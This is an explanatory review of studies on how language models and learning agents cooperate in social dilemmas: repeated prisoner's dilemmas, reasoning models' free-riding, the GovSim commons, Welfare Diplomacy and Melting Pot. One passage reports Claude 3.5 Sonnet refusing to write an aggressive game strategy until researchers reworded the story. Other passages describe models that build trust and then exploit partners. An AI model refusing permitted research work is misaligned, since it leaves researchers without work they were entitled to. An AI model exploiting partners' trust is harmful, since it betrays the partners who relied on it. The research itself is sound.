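The headline fall in cooperation at OpenAI, from 50.3% to 1.5%, compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Cooperation also fell steeply within each of these small lines, but among the full-size models, GPT-5.4 reversed most of the decline. At Google, cooperation rose just as clearly in the Flash line, while the newer Pro model cooperated less than its predecessor. The table still supports Affonso's warning that a company replacing a model with its successor can't assume the new one will treat partners the same way.

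### What an average rate hides

Affonso also calculated two conditional cooperation rates for each model: how often it cooperated after its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and how often it did so after its partner had defected. Together with the cooperation rates for the last two rounds, these distinguish models that have similar average cooperation rates.

| Model | Average | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
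|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Two models outside the table, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral's small model Ministral 14B, had similar average cooperation rates, at 39.8% and 37.5%. But Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner cooperated and 5.1% after its partner defected, compared with 48.3% and 24.1% for Ministral. A partner therefore loses much more cooperation by defecting against Haiku than against Ministral. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so a partner could do well by defecting against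 it.

The conditional rates also help with a weakness in the design. The sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine larger ones, which cost far more to run, played only the fixed strategies, once per pairing. So Opus and Haiku faced different background populations. In the rounds Affonso used for the conditional rates, Opus was responding to a partner's cooperation 72% of the time and Haiku only 50%. A model's overall rate in these rounds is

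p × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − p) × (rate after defection)

where p is the share of rounds that follow a partner's cooperation. This gives about 68% for Opus and 37% for Haiku, a gap of 31 points. If Opus had responded to Haiku's mix of moves at its own conditional rates, it would have cooperated 49% of the time, and the gap would be 12 points. With Opus's mix for both, the gap would be 17. Partners therefore account for roughly half of the difference, or somewhat more. Not all of that is unfair to Haiku, since a partner playing tit-for-tat defects only because the model did so first. GPT-5 Nano's low rate, on the other hand, has little to do with its partners: with Opus's mix it would still have cooperated less than 2% of the time.

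Cooperation rates conditioned only on the previous round can also obscure the difference between tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Both strategies defect immediately after a partner defects, but if the partner returns to cooperating, tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. These rates group such partners with those who have never defected. Affonso describes the larger Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as close to grim trigger because the Gemini models cooperated even less often after a defection, but that behavior doesn't distinguish the two strategies. Akata and colleagues test the difference directly with a partner that defects once.

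### Cooperation in the last round

The larger Claude models stand out because they kept cooperating in round ten. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of its 72 games, compared with 40 in round nine. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-4.1 showed almost the same drop, so it isn't limited to Google's models.

Affonso reads the Claude result as a sign that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for these models, something they pursue for its own sake. He cites as support that their written reasoning still refers to fairness and mutual benefit in the final round. He calls Gemini 3 Pro a "strategic exploiter" because it builds trust and then takes advantage of it.

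A simple program that plays tit-for-tat and ignores the round number would fit the data equally well, since it would also cooperate about as often in round ten as in round nine. Affonso concedes that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction here, and that his design can't rule this out. Akata and colleagues saw the same lack of change in GPT-4's final round and drew the opposite conclusion, suggesting that GPT-4 may be unable to do backward induction and long-term planning. GPT-4 was mostly defecting by then, while Claude was mostly cooperating, which may be why the same pattern looks like a limitation in GPT-4 and a virtue in Claude.

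If the models have a terminal value, the conditional rates show that it can't be cooperation for its own sake. Opus almost never cooperated with a partner who had just defected, so at most it values returning cooperation. The models' written reasoning is weak evidence of a terminal value, because a model could explain a habit the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9% to 32.2% in the last round, which also makes it hard to generalize about the whole family.

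Sonnet 4.5 should be able to work out that defecting earns more points in the last round, though neither study tested this. The reasoning takes only one step, because the partner can't respond once the game ends. When Tewolde and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to maximise its own points in single-round dilemmas, it defected consistently, so it can evidently find the dominant action when a game has just one round. The tenth round of ten is the same kind of game. A researcher could check whether a model recognises this by asking it, just before its last move, which option would earn it more points. If the model answers correctly and then cooperates, it has shown a propensity to cooperate, whereas a wrong answer shows only that it misread the game.

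### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Developers train some models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, to improve their results in mathematics and programming. Several researchers have asked whether working through these steps also makes models more selfish, an idea that comes from research on people. Rand and colleagues found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute, a pattern they called "spontaneous giving and calculated greed", though other researchers dispute their interpretation.

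In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models from four developers, with and without reasoning, and ran each game 100 times. The table gives the percentage of single-round games in which each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
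| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair. The drop was almost total for Google's models but small for Anthropic's. DeepSeek's V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

Two models from the same developer may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o with and without reasoning. In the public goods game, it cooperated 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% when it first wrote out fifteen steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again cut its cooperation by more than half. These results are the strongest evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation, at least for that model.

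The researchers then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. Groups with two of each model began with a joint cooperation rate of 57.5% and ended below 50%. Li and Shirado cite another of Axelrod's rules for players, which is not to be too clever.

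Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), whose subtitle states that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. A year later, *CoopEval*, which Guzman Piedrahita co-wrote, complicated that claim. In its single-round dilemmas, Gemini 3 Flash defected consistently whether its reasoning was on or off, and a small Qwen model without built-in reasoning also defected consistently. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so the habit of calculation remains even without visible reasoning.

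Affonso's results are sometimes hard to reconcile with a general effect of reasoning. In his three comparisons, cooperation fell slightly with reasoning for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 39.8% to 39.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 28.5% to 26.5%), but was higher for DeepSeek R1 (36.6%) than for V3 (31.0%). The high rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and its siblings show that a highly capable model can cooperate often. But Affonso's list of models records them as running without a thinking mode, so their results aren't evidence of what happens when such a model reasons at length.

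The length of the game may explain much of the disagreement. More thought leads a player to defect in a single-round dilemma, where defection is the dominant action, but in a repeated game it can also lead the player to notice that the partner will respond. DeepSeek R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's single-round dilemmas, but it cooperated in more than a third of its moves in Affonso's mostly ten-round games. The o1 groups are a partial exception, since they cooperated only about 20% of the time over ten rounds. But they had not been told that the game would continue, and each o1 that defected met mostly defectors in return.

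Reasoning made several models from 2024 and early 2025 much less cooperative in single-round games whose prompt set no goal, but it made little difference in Affonso's repeated games. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the titles of these studies suggest.

### When the instruction supplies the goal

The studies also differ in what they asked the models to achieve, which can affect the results. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models wrote complete strategies, much as people once did for Axelrod's tournaments, and the researchers turned these into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds.

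Under the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other in 30% of moves, its neutral ones in 99% and its cooperative ones in 100%. Changing one word in the instruction therefore changed the cooperation rate by up to 70 percentage points. The neutral strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat. When aggressive strategies played neutral ones, the aggressive strategies earned 2.26 points per round and the neutral ones 1.55, but two neutral strategies playing each other earned 2.99 each.

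Models do not follow such instructions perfectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics who could hide their findings from a colleague, so the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering. Phelps and Russell found that the older GPT-3.5 could act out selfish and altruistic attitudes only to some extent, according to the summary of their work in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*.

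| Study | Rounds | Goal or attitude in the prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | 10, announced | None in the main runs | GPT-4 never cooperated again after one defection |
| Li and Shirado | 1 in the main comparison | None | 0–100% cooperation, usually much lower with reasoning |
| Affonso | Mostly 10, announced | None in the printed example | 1.5–71.5% cooperation |
| Willis and colleagues | 1,000 | Aggressive, cooperative or neutral | 30–100% for GPT-4o's strategies against their own kind |
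| Tewolde and colleagues | 1, without added arrangements | Maximise own points | Newer models defected almost every time |

Two of these studies come close to a controlled comparison. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one in *CoopEval*, multiplied by 100, and in both public goods games a contributor gets back half of what it puts in. Both studies tested GPT-4o in a single round. When given no goal, it cooperated 95% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 96% in the public goods game. When told to maximise its own points, it cooperated about half the time in most dilemmas and about 20% in the public goods game.

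The instruction may not account for the whole drop, because Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-4o reason before it answered. In Li and Shirado's study, reasoning alone brought cooperation down to 33%. The two causes can't be separated here, and they may not be distinct. Li and Shirado print an example of the steps that GPT-4o wrote for itself when made to reason, and the last one includes "ensure self-interest", a goal the prompt hadn't given it.

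When a researcher tells a model to maximise its own points, a single-round dilemma measures reasoning and obedience. In a repeated game, cooperating can be the best way to follow the same instruction, so a high cooperation rate reflects skill and is little evidence of goodwill. Tewolde and colleagues therefore present their benchmark to developers as a measure of the reasoning that cooperation requires.

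Leaving the goal out does not solve the problem, because a model then has to infer what the points are for and what the researcher wants. Li and Shirado told their models they were in a study and called the common pot a "group project", which some models may have taken as a hint. The measured cooperation rate is therefore a default under one particular wording.

A better test would give the same model the same game under three instructions: maximise its own points, maximise the total, and no goal at all. If it defects in a single-round prisoner's dilemma when told to pursue its own points and cooperates when told to pursue the total, it understands the game and can play either way, so its choice without a goal is evidence of a propensity. If it cooperates under all three instructions, it may be generous, or it may not have understood the payoffs. Akata and colleagues added explicit goals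 as a check, but GPT-4 was already defecting in nearly every round, so a selfish goal could raise its defection rate only slightly. Affonso registered a plan to vary the goal but did not carry it out at scale, so we know only the default behaviour of most of his 25 models.

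## Shared resources and divided interests over time

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses between moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect", and the researcher counts how often the player cooperates. Crews sharing a fishery instead decide each week how much to catch, and only the pattern of a crew's catches over a season shows whether it held back for the sake of the others.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) argues that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not single actions. It comes in degrees, and players can see what others are starting to do and respond. An agent must also learn how to carry out a cooperative or selfish plan, and one may be much harder to learn than the other.

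### Finding the dilemma in a longer game

A long game has no ready-made payoff table, so Leibo and colleagues build one. They take some policies they regard as cooperative and some they regard as defecting, have them play whole games against each other, and average the totals. As in a single round, R stands for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and T for defecting against a cooperator, who gets S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

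R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S,

and if at least one of T > R and P > S also holds. The condition 2R > T + S means that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. Leibo and colleagues call T > R greed, because exploiting a cooperator pays, and P > S fear, because being the only cooperator is worse than joint defection. The prisoner's dilemma has both. The stag hunt has only fear.

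In the game Gathering, two learning agents collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each apple is worth 1 point and reappears after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only benefit is that the agent has the apples to itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful.

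The researchers classified the policies only after training. They chose a measure of behaviour, here how often an agent fires, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold counted as cooperative, those above the upper one counted as defecting, and those in between counted as neither. To build the payoff table, they used agents trained with plentiful resources as the cooperators and agents trained with scarce resources as the defectors. When the resulting payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

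The labels are only as accurate as the measure used to assign them. An agent that fires only at rivals who fired first could count as a defector, much as tit-for-tat has a low cooperation rate against a partner who always defects.

Skill also affects the measure. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together when it is caught. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so the larger networks learned the harder behaviour in each game. All the agents learned to collect reward for themselves, so the difference is not evidence of goodwill.

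### Harvesting apples and cleaning a river

Apples in Gathering return on a timer, so agents can't permanently deplete the orchard. Perolat and colleagues studied agents in an orchard that can be depleted. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes its regrowth rate as proportional to the number of apples nearby, so a patch with eight apples recovers twice as fast as one with four, and an empty patch never recovers. Each apple gives its picker a point but slows regrowth for everyone, so agents cooperate by leaving fruit on the trees.

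The river-cleaning game, known as Cleanup, is a public goods game in which agents must contribute work, not just show restraint. Several agents share an orchard and a river. Waste builds up in the river, and the dirtier it gets, the more slowly the apples grow, until they stop growing. An agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no points and takes time away from picking apples, while the agents who stay in the orchard collect the benefit.

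Counting how often each agent cleans can mislead researchers. If two cleaners are enough for the whole group, a third would waste its time, so an agent that never cleans may be either free-riding or doing its part in a division of labour. Payoffs help distinguish the two. If the agents take turns at the river, their total payoffs will be similar, but if the same two always clean, those two will earn very little.

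Researchers still build test suites for learning agents from such dilemmas. Examples include *SocialJax* (2025) and the older Melting Pot, which tests agents with partners they did not meet in training. But *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) points out that communication and long-term planning play only a limited role in Melting Pot. Language models made it possible to test both skills.

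### A year of fishing in GovSim

GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, is the best-known test of this kind for language models. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five copies of a model play fishermen who share a lake. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, which is also the most it can hold. Each month has four steps:

1. Each fisherman privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
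2. The program removes all the catches at once. If the fishermen ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish at random, ton by ton.
3. The program announces what everyone caught, and the fishermen discuss it.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and fishing ends for good.

A run lasts up to 12 months, but the instructions don't mention a final month, so the fishermen can't reason backward from a known last round. Their goal is to earn as much as they can in the long run. Two other versions use the same arithmetic with different stories, one about shepherds on a shared pasture and the other about factories that pollute a river.

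With a stock of h tons, the group can take x tons without shrinking it as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so the limit is half the stock. For a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 per fisherman. Going only slightly over the limit is enough to destroy the lake within three months:

| Month | Each takes 10 tons | Each tries to take 12 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tons, 50 left, doubles to 100 | 100 tons, 40 left, doubles to 80 |
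| 2 | 100 tons, 50 left, doubles to 100 | 80 tons, 20 left, doubles to 40 |
| 3 | 100 tons, 50 left, doubles to 100 | 40 tons, none left |
| Total per fisherman | 120 tons after 12 months | 32 tons |

If the group empties the lake in the first month, each fisherman gets 20 tons on average. Seven of the thirteen models in the main comparison averaged between 20 and 20.5 tons.

Greed is a poor explanation for those models' behavior, because taking everything is usually a bad strategy even for a selfish player. Suppose four fishermen keep to 10 tons. If the fifth takes all of the remaining 60, he gains 50 tons once and loses 10 in every later month, so he comes out ahead only if he expects fewer than five more months. A patient fisherman has reason to take everything only if he thinks the others are about to empty the lake anyway. His choice between taking 10 tons and taking everything therefore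 involves fear but not greed, as in the stag hunt. Five selfish fishermen who planned ahead and trusted each other to do the same would preserve the lake, so its survival is not evidence of generosity.

### Which models kept the resource alive

Piatti and colleagues ran each story five times per model. The table shows how many runs lasted the full 12 months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate |
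|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

No other model kept any resource going for a full year. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Opus was a single run. The story used to present the resource affected the results as much as the choice of model. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run but never the pasture, though both scenarios used the same numbers. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery was easier because it involves only one quantity, fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass.

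The survival rate also doesn't measure waste, since a group that never fished would have a perfect one. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo saved all their fisheries, but GPT-4o's fishermen caught only 71 tons each, compared with 109 for GPT-4-turbo's and a sustainable maximum of 120. In one conversation that Piatti and colleagues print, the group has just caught 49 tons, which lets the lake refill completely, and a fisherman proposes a limit of 40 to be safe. That would leave 60 tons, enough to double to 120, but the lake holds only 100, so the group would give up fish every month and gain nothing.

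To test how robust the good outcomes were, the researchers added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents after giving each group three months to settle on a norm. They told the newcomer that it wanted money and did not care whether any fish remained. All the fisheries survived, but every pasture and river collapsed.

All these models are now old, so the 2024 survival rates are best read as history. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found the same successes and failures as the original, and found that the newer DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4-turbo. Translating the instructions into Japanese made little difference. Several studies from 2026 use newer models but also change the game, so their results would not be directly comparable with those in the table. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the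 relationships between agents, using GPT-4.1 among other models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize whatever is left in the pool, whereas GovSim's fishermen all have equal rights.

### Talk, and "what if everybody did that?"

Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs. Averaged over the three stories, the share of catches above the sustainable level rose from about 24% to 45%. The researchers call communication critical, but its effect on survival was less clear. The resource lasted about one month less without discussion, a difference that was not statistically significant.

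The average combines opposite effects of removing discussion. Without it, GPT-4o's rivers lasted 2.4 months instead of 9.2, but its fisheries all survived, and Qwen-110B's fisheries lasted longer than they had with discussion. Talking seems to have helped some groups agree on a limit, while others managed without it or agreed on a bad limit. A test without discussion, such as the version of GovSim in *Theory of Scene* (2026), therefore measures something different from the original.

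The other experiment drew on universalisation, which means judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Across the models they tested, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units. Claude 3 Haiku, which had emptied every lake in the first month, saved all five. GPT-4o saved every resource in all three stories.

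The improvement may not come from moral reasoning alone, because the sentence also states the sustainable limit, which the agents otherwise had to work out for themselves. GPT-4o's results suggest that knowing the limit accounts for much of the improvement. Its fisheries all survived without the hint, but with it the catch rose from 71 to 117 tons per fisherman. Knowing the exact limit would lead an agent to catch more fish, but a moral appeal to restraint probably wouldn't. A cleaner experiment would give some agents only the limit and others only the question about "everyone".

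### Poor planning or selfishness?

Piatti and colleagues attribute most collapses to the models' inability to foresee the long-term effects of overuse. They tested this by asking each model short questions about the game, but the results for Llama 3 70B show how hard it is to identify a single cause. It was right every time when asked for the largest equal catch that would not shrink the stock. But when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time, and in the full game it emptied every lake in the first month.

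So Llama could find the limit but did not use it. With the hint, it saved every fishery and river, which suggests it was not trying to take as much as possible. But even with the hint, it destroyed every pasture in the first month, although it had answered 97% of the questions about the pasture's limit correctly. Neither bad arithmetic nor consistent selfishness explains all of these results.

Across models, the share of sustainable answers to "how much would you catch?" accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. But that question is nearly the same as the first move of the game, so the answers predict a collapse but don't explain why it happens.

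Mistakes are also more likely in complicated games. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 on classic games and negotiations. The models often departed from rational play, especially when the payoff tables were larger or the sequences of moves longer. Giving them step-by-step procedures for finding the best strategy brought them closer to it. These were not shared-resource games, but similar errors are likely in GovSim, where each fisherman must choose among 101 possible catches every month and predict what four partners will do. Giving the fishermen similar procedures could help explain why the lake collapses. If help with the calculation alone prevents the collapse, poor planning was the cause. If the lake still collapses, selfishness becomes a more plausible explanation, though fear of what the others will do is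 another.

A group can also collapse because its members reject rules that would save it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), GovSim agents write binding laws as computer code and vote on them. In the harshest version, fishing cannot support all five agents. They wrote laws that would have saved the group, some of which removed members, and then voted them down. Neither greed nor poor planning seems to explain this collapse, since the agents had evidently thought of a solution and voiced ethical concerns throughout. A survival rate does not distinguish it from collapses that do have those causes.

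In more complex games, more of these explanations remain possible, so experiments that separate ability from willingness tend to use simpler tasks, where the helpful move is easy to find.

### A version of Diplomacy in which peace pays

The danger in GovSim is that everyone takes too much, and Welfare Diplomacy adds the danger of attack. It is based on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers fight over 34 supply centres and negotiate in private between moves. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. Alliances are useful for a time, but because only one player can win, the players as a group have nothing to gain from peace.

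Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules. Each winter, a player now earns points equal to the number of centres it holds minus the number of military units it has. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and players try to maximise their own points, with no overall winner. A player with five centres and five units therefore earns nothing that year, but would earn five points if it disbanded all its units. A neighbour that kept an army could then capture the undefended centres.

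The researchers prove that peace can be a Nash equilibrium on a simplified board with at least six players. In this equilibrium, everyone disbands in the same year, and if anyone rearms and attacks, the others retaliate together. Disbanding earlier leaves all the players better off but makes them more dependent on being able to organise that retaliation. The proof excludes disbanding two years before the end, because the others would not have time to respond to an attacker, who could then keep its gains.

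Next, the researchers had six models from 2023 or earlier play ten-year games against copies of themselves. They scored each group by its Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' points instead of adding them. Two players with 5 points each score 25, while two with 9 and 1 score 9, though both pairs total 10 points. GPT-4 did best, and it and Claude 2.0 beat a policy that chose moves at random, but many of the agents did no better than that policy. The models also captured fewer centres from each other than in ordinary Diplomacy, which shows that they responded to the new scoring but not that they could keep the peace under pressure.

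To test that, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that at first plays like GPT-4. Once the other players have disbanded most of their units, or after three years, it switches to a program trained for conquest. Near the end, or once it holds more than ten centres, it disbands its own army and collects the points.

A single exploiter could benefit while leaving the others worse off. The models failed to defend themselves, kept disbanding their forces next to openly aggressive neighbours, and continued to assume the attacker had peaceful motives. Mukobi and colleagues call them "extremely dovish and credulous". GPT-4's high score in games against copies of itself had therefore depended on nobody attacking. Until someone invades, players who have not noticed the danger can score as well as those who have deterred an attack.

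These results come from only a few games. The prompts for most games totaled more than three million tokens (words or pieces of words), so cost limited the researchers to five games per condition. They ran only one game for each set of exploiters.

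## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Copies of one agent, such as the GPT-4 players in Welfare Diplomacy, are unusually easy partners for each other because they share every habit. They can work well together by relying on conventions that other agents don't know, so a self-play score doesn't show whether they could work well with anyone else.

### A code that only two agents know

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, left or right. One agent, the sender, sees where it is and can only light a red lamp or a blue one. The other, the receiver, sees the lamp and picks a box, and both get 1 point if it contains the prize. Two codes work perfectly: red for left and blue for right, or the reverse. Two agents that learn together settle on one of these codes by chance and then score 1 every time.

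If we train a second pair in the same way from a different random start and swap the receivers, the new partners score 1 when both pairs have learned the same code, which happens half the time. Otherwise the receiver picks the wrong box every time, so the average is 0.5, the same as guessing. With five boxes and five lamps there are 120 perfect codes, and new partners average only 0.2, though each agent still scores 1 with its original partner.

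Nobody in this game has a reason to defect, so the failure is purely one of coordination. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call such arbitrary conventions "handshakes" and report in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that the best self-play policies commonly contain them.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to work with independently trained partners the first time they meet. Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem in which an agent joins teammates of any kind, including some that weren't designed to work with unfamiliar partners. In the lamp game, two agents trained for zero-shot coordination can both avoid arbitrary codes, but an ad hoc teammate may have to watch its partner for several rounds to work out a code the partner already uses.

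### Other-play

In a variant of the game, the sender can also lift a lid to show the receiver the prize, but the pair then gets only 0.8 points. Agents trained in self-play will not use the lid, because they get 1 point by using a lamp code.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed what the agents are trained to maximise:

self-play: J(π, π)

other-play: the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all φ in Φ

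J is the expected score of two partners, π is a policy, and Φ is the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling, such as swapping red and blue, that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels swapped. A lamp code scores 1 with a partner who uses the same labels and 0 with one whose colours are swapped, so its average is 0.5. Lifting the lid scores 0.8 with both partners, so other-play favours it.

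| Trained by | Learned policy | Score with own partner | Average score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Lamp code | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other-play | Lifting the lid | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A benchmark that tested these agents only with their own partners would rank them in the reverse order of how well they cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

Hu and colleagues tried other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must lay cards down in order, guided by hints about colour or number. Hints are limited, so skilled players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning, which leaves room for private codes. Agents trained with other-play coordinated better with partners they had not met, including people. The researchers do not call it a "silver bullet", and someone has to tell the algorithm what the symmetries are, which is a demanding requirement.

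Later work tries to remove that requirement. Finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard, so Cui and colleagues instead train a hierarchy of agents, each of which learns to respond to the one below it. They report competitive results in Hanabi, including with a bot built to resemble a human player. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning relabellings that preserve the expected score of well-trained agents. Applying these relabellings to agents after training improved coordination in every population the paper considered.

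Researchers often test zero-shot coordination methods by running the same training program from several random seeds and pairing the resulting agents. The agents have not trained together, but they share an algorithm, a network design and many settings, which weakens the test. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem by examining how robust the methods are to implementation details.

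### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

A stranger may misunderstand an agent and, when their interests conflict, may also exploit it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a test suite that covers both dangers. It gives the example of a company that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or will soon fill the roads, so the cars have to cope with either.

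The test has five steps:

1. The designers build a substrate, which is the physical part of a game: the map, the objects and the rules. In Cleanup, it includes the orchard and the polluted river.
2. A researcher trains a focal population, the agents under test, in that substrate, by any method and for as long as necessary.
3. The designers separately train a background population of bots. They usually start with a behaviour they want and reward the bots for it. One Cleanup bot cleans the river only when other players are cleaning.
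4. The designers combine the substrate and the bots into a scenario, which they use only for testing. The focal agents enter it without further training.
5. The focal agents' average payoff is the score. The bots' payoffs do not count.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, so the test measures whether the focal agents' way of doing things still works when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the focal agents have to adapt to them. A third mode, universalisation, fills every place with copies of a single focal agent.

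The designers draw each focal player independently, which penalises a fixed division of labour. Suppose half of a trained population cleans the river and the other half only picks apples. With five focal players, one game in 32 will have no cleaner, and in universalisation mode half will have none. Leibo and colleagues saw this problem in a game about chemical reactions, where one population did well in ordinary scenarios but badly in universalisation mode because some of its agents relied on others to do a particular job.

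To compare scores across games, the researchers rescaled them so that the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The agents include one that moves at random and "exploiters" trained directly on the scenario.

### What the first evaluations found

The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version that rewarded agents for their own payoff and a prosocial version that rewarded them for the group's average.

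In a version of the stag hunt, two of the prosocial populations did about as well among themselves as their selfish counterparts did, but with unfamiliar bots their scores fell close to the random agent's. These populations had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. But in Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance. Selfish agents scored higher overall.

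In visitor mode, the background bots earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games that the prosocial agents had failed to learn. Melting Pot's main measure counts only the focal players' payoffs, so the prosocial agents scored lower even though unfamiliar partners generally earned more with them.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Of the three algorithms, V-MPO had ranked first in 2021 and A3C last, but now a revised A3C ranked first and V-MPO second. The researchers attribute this mainly to a component that keeps rewards of different sizes on a common scale, which V-MPO had from the start and A3C gained only in the second version. If they are right, the first ranking partly measured a technical detail unrelated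 to interacting with strangers.

In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained one. The bots they were paired with were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. A newcomer can therefore score well just because its partners do well without it.

The common scale can mislead too. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. For example, if the worst score is −100 and the best is 10, agents that all defect and earn 0 get a rescaled score of 0.91.

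### A contest won by hand-written programs

In 2023 the suite's designers and others held a contest using it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest attracted more than 600 participants. It used four substrates: a prisoner's dilemma arena, Cleanup, a game about sharing territory, and a berry-growing game in which fruit ripens faster if everyone plants one colour but players prefer different colours. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight beat the best existing agent.

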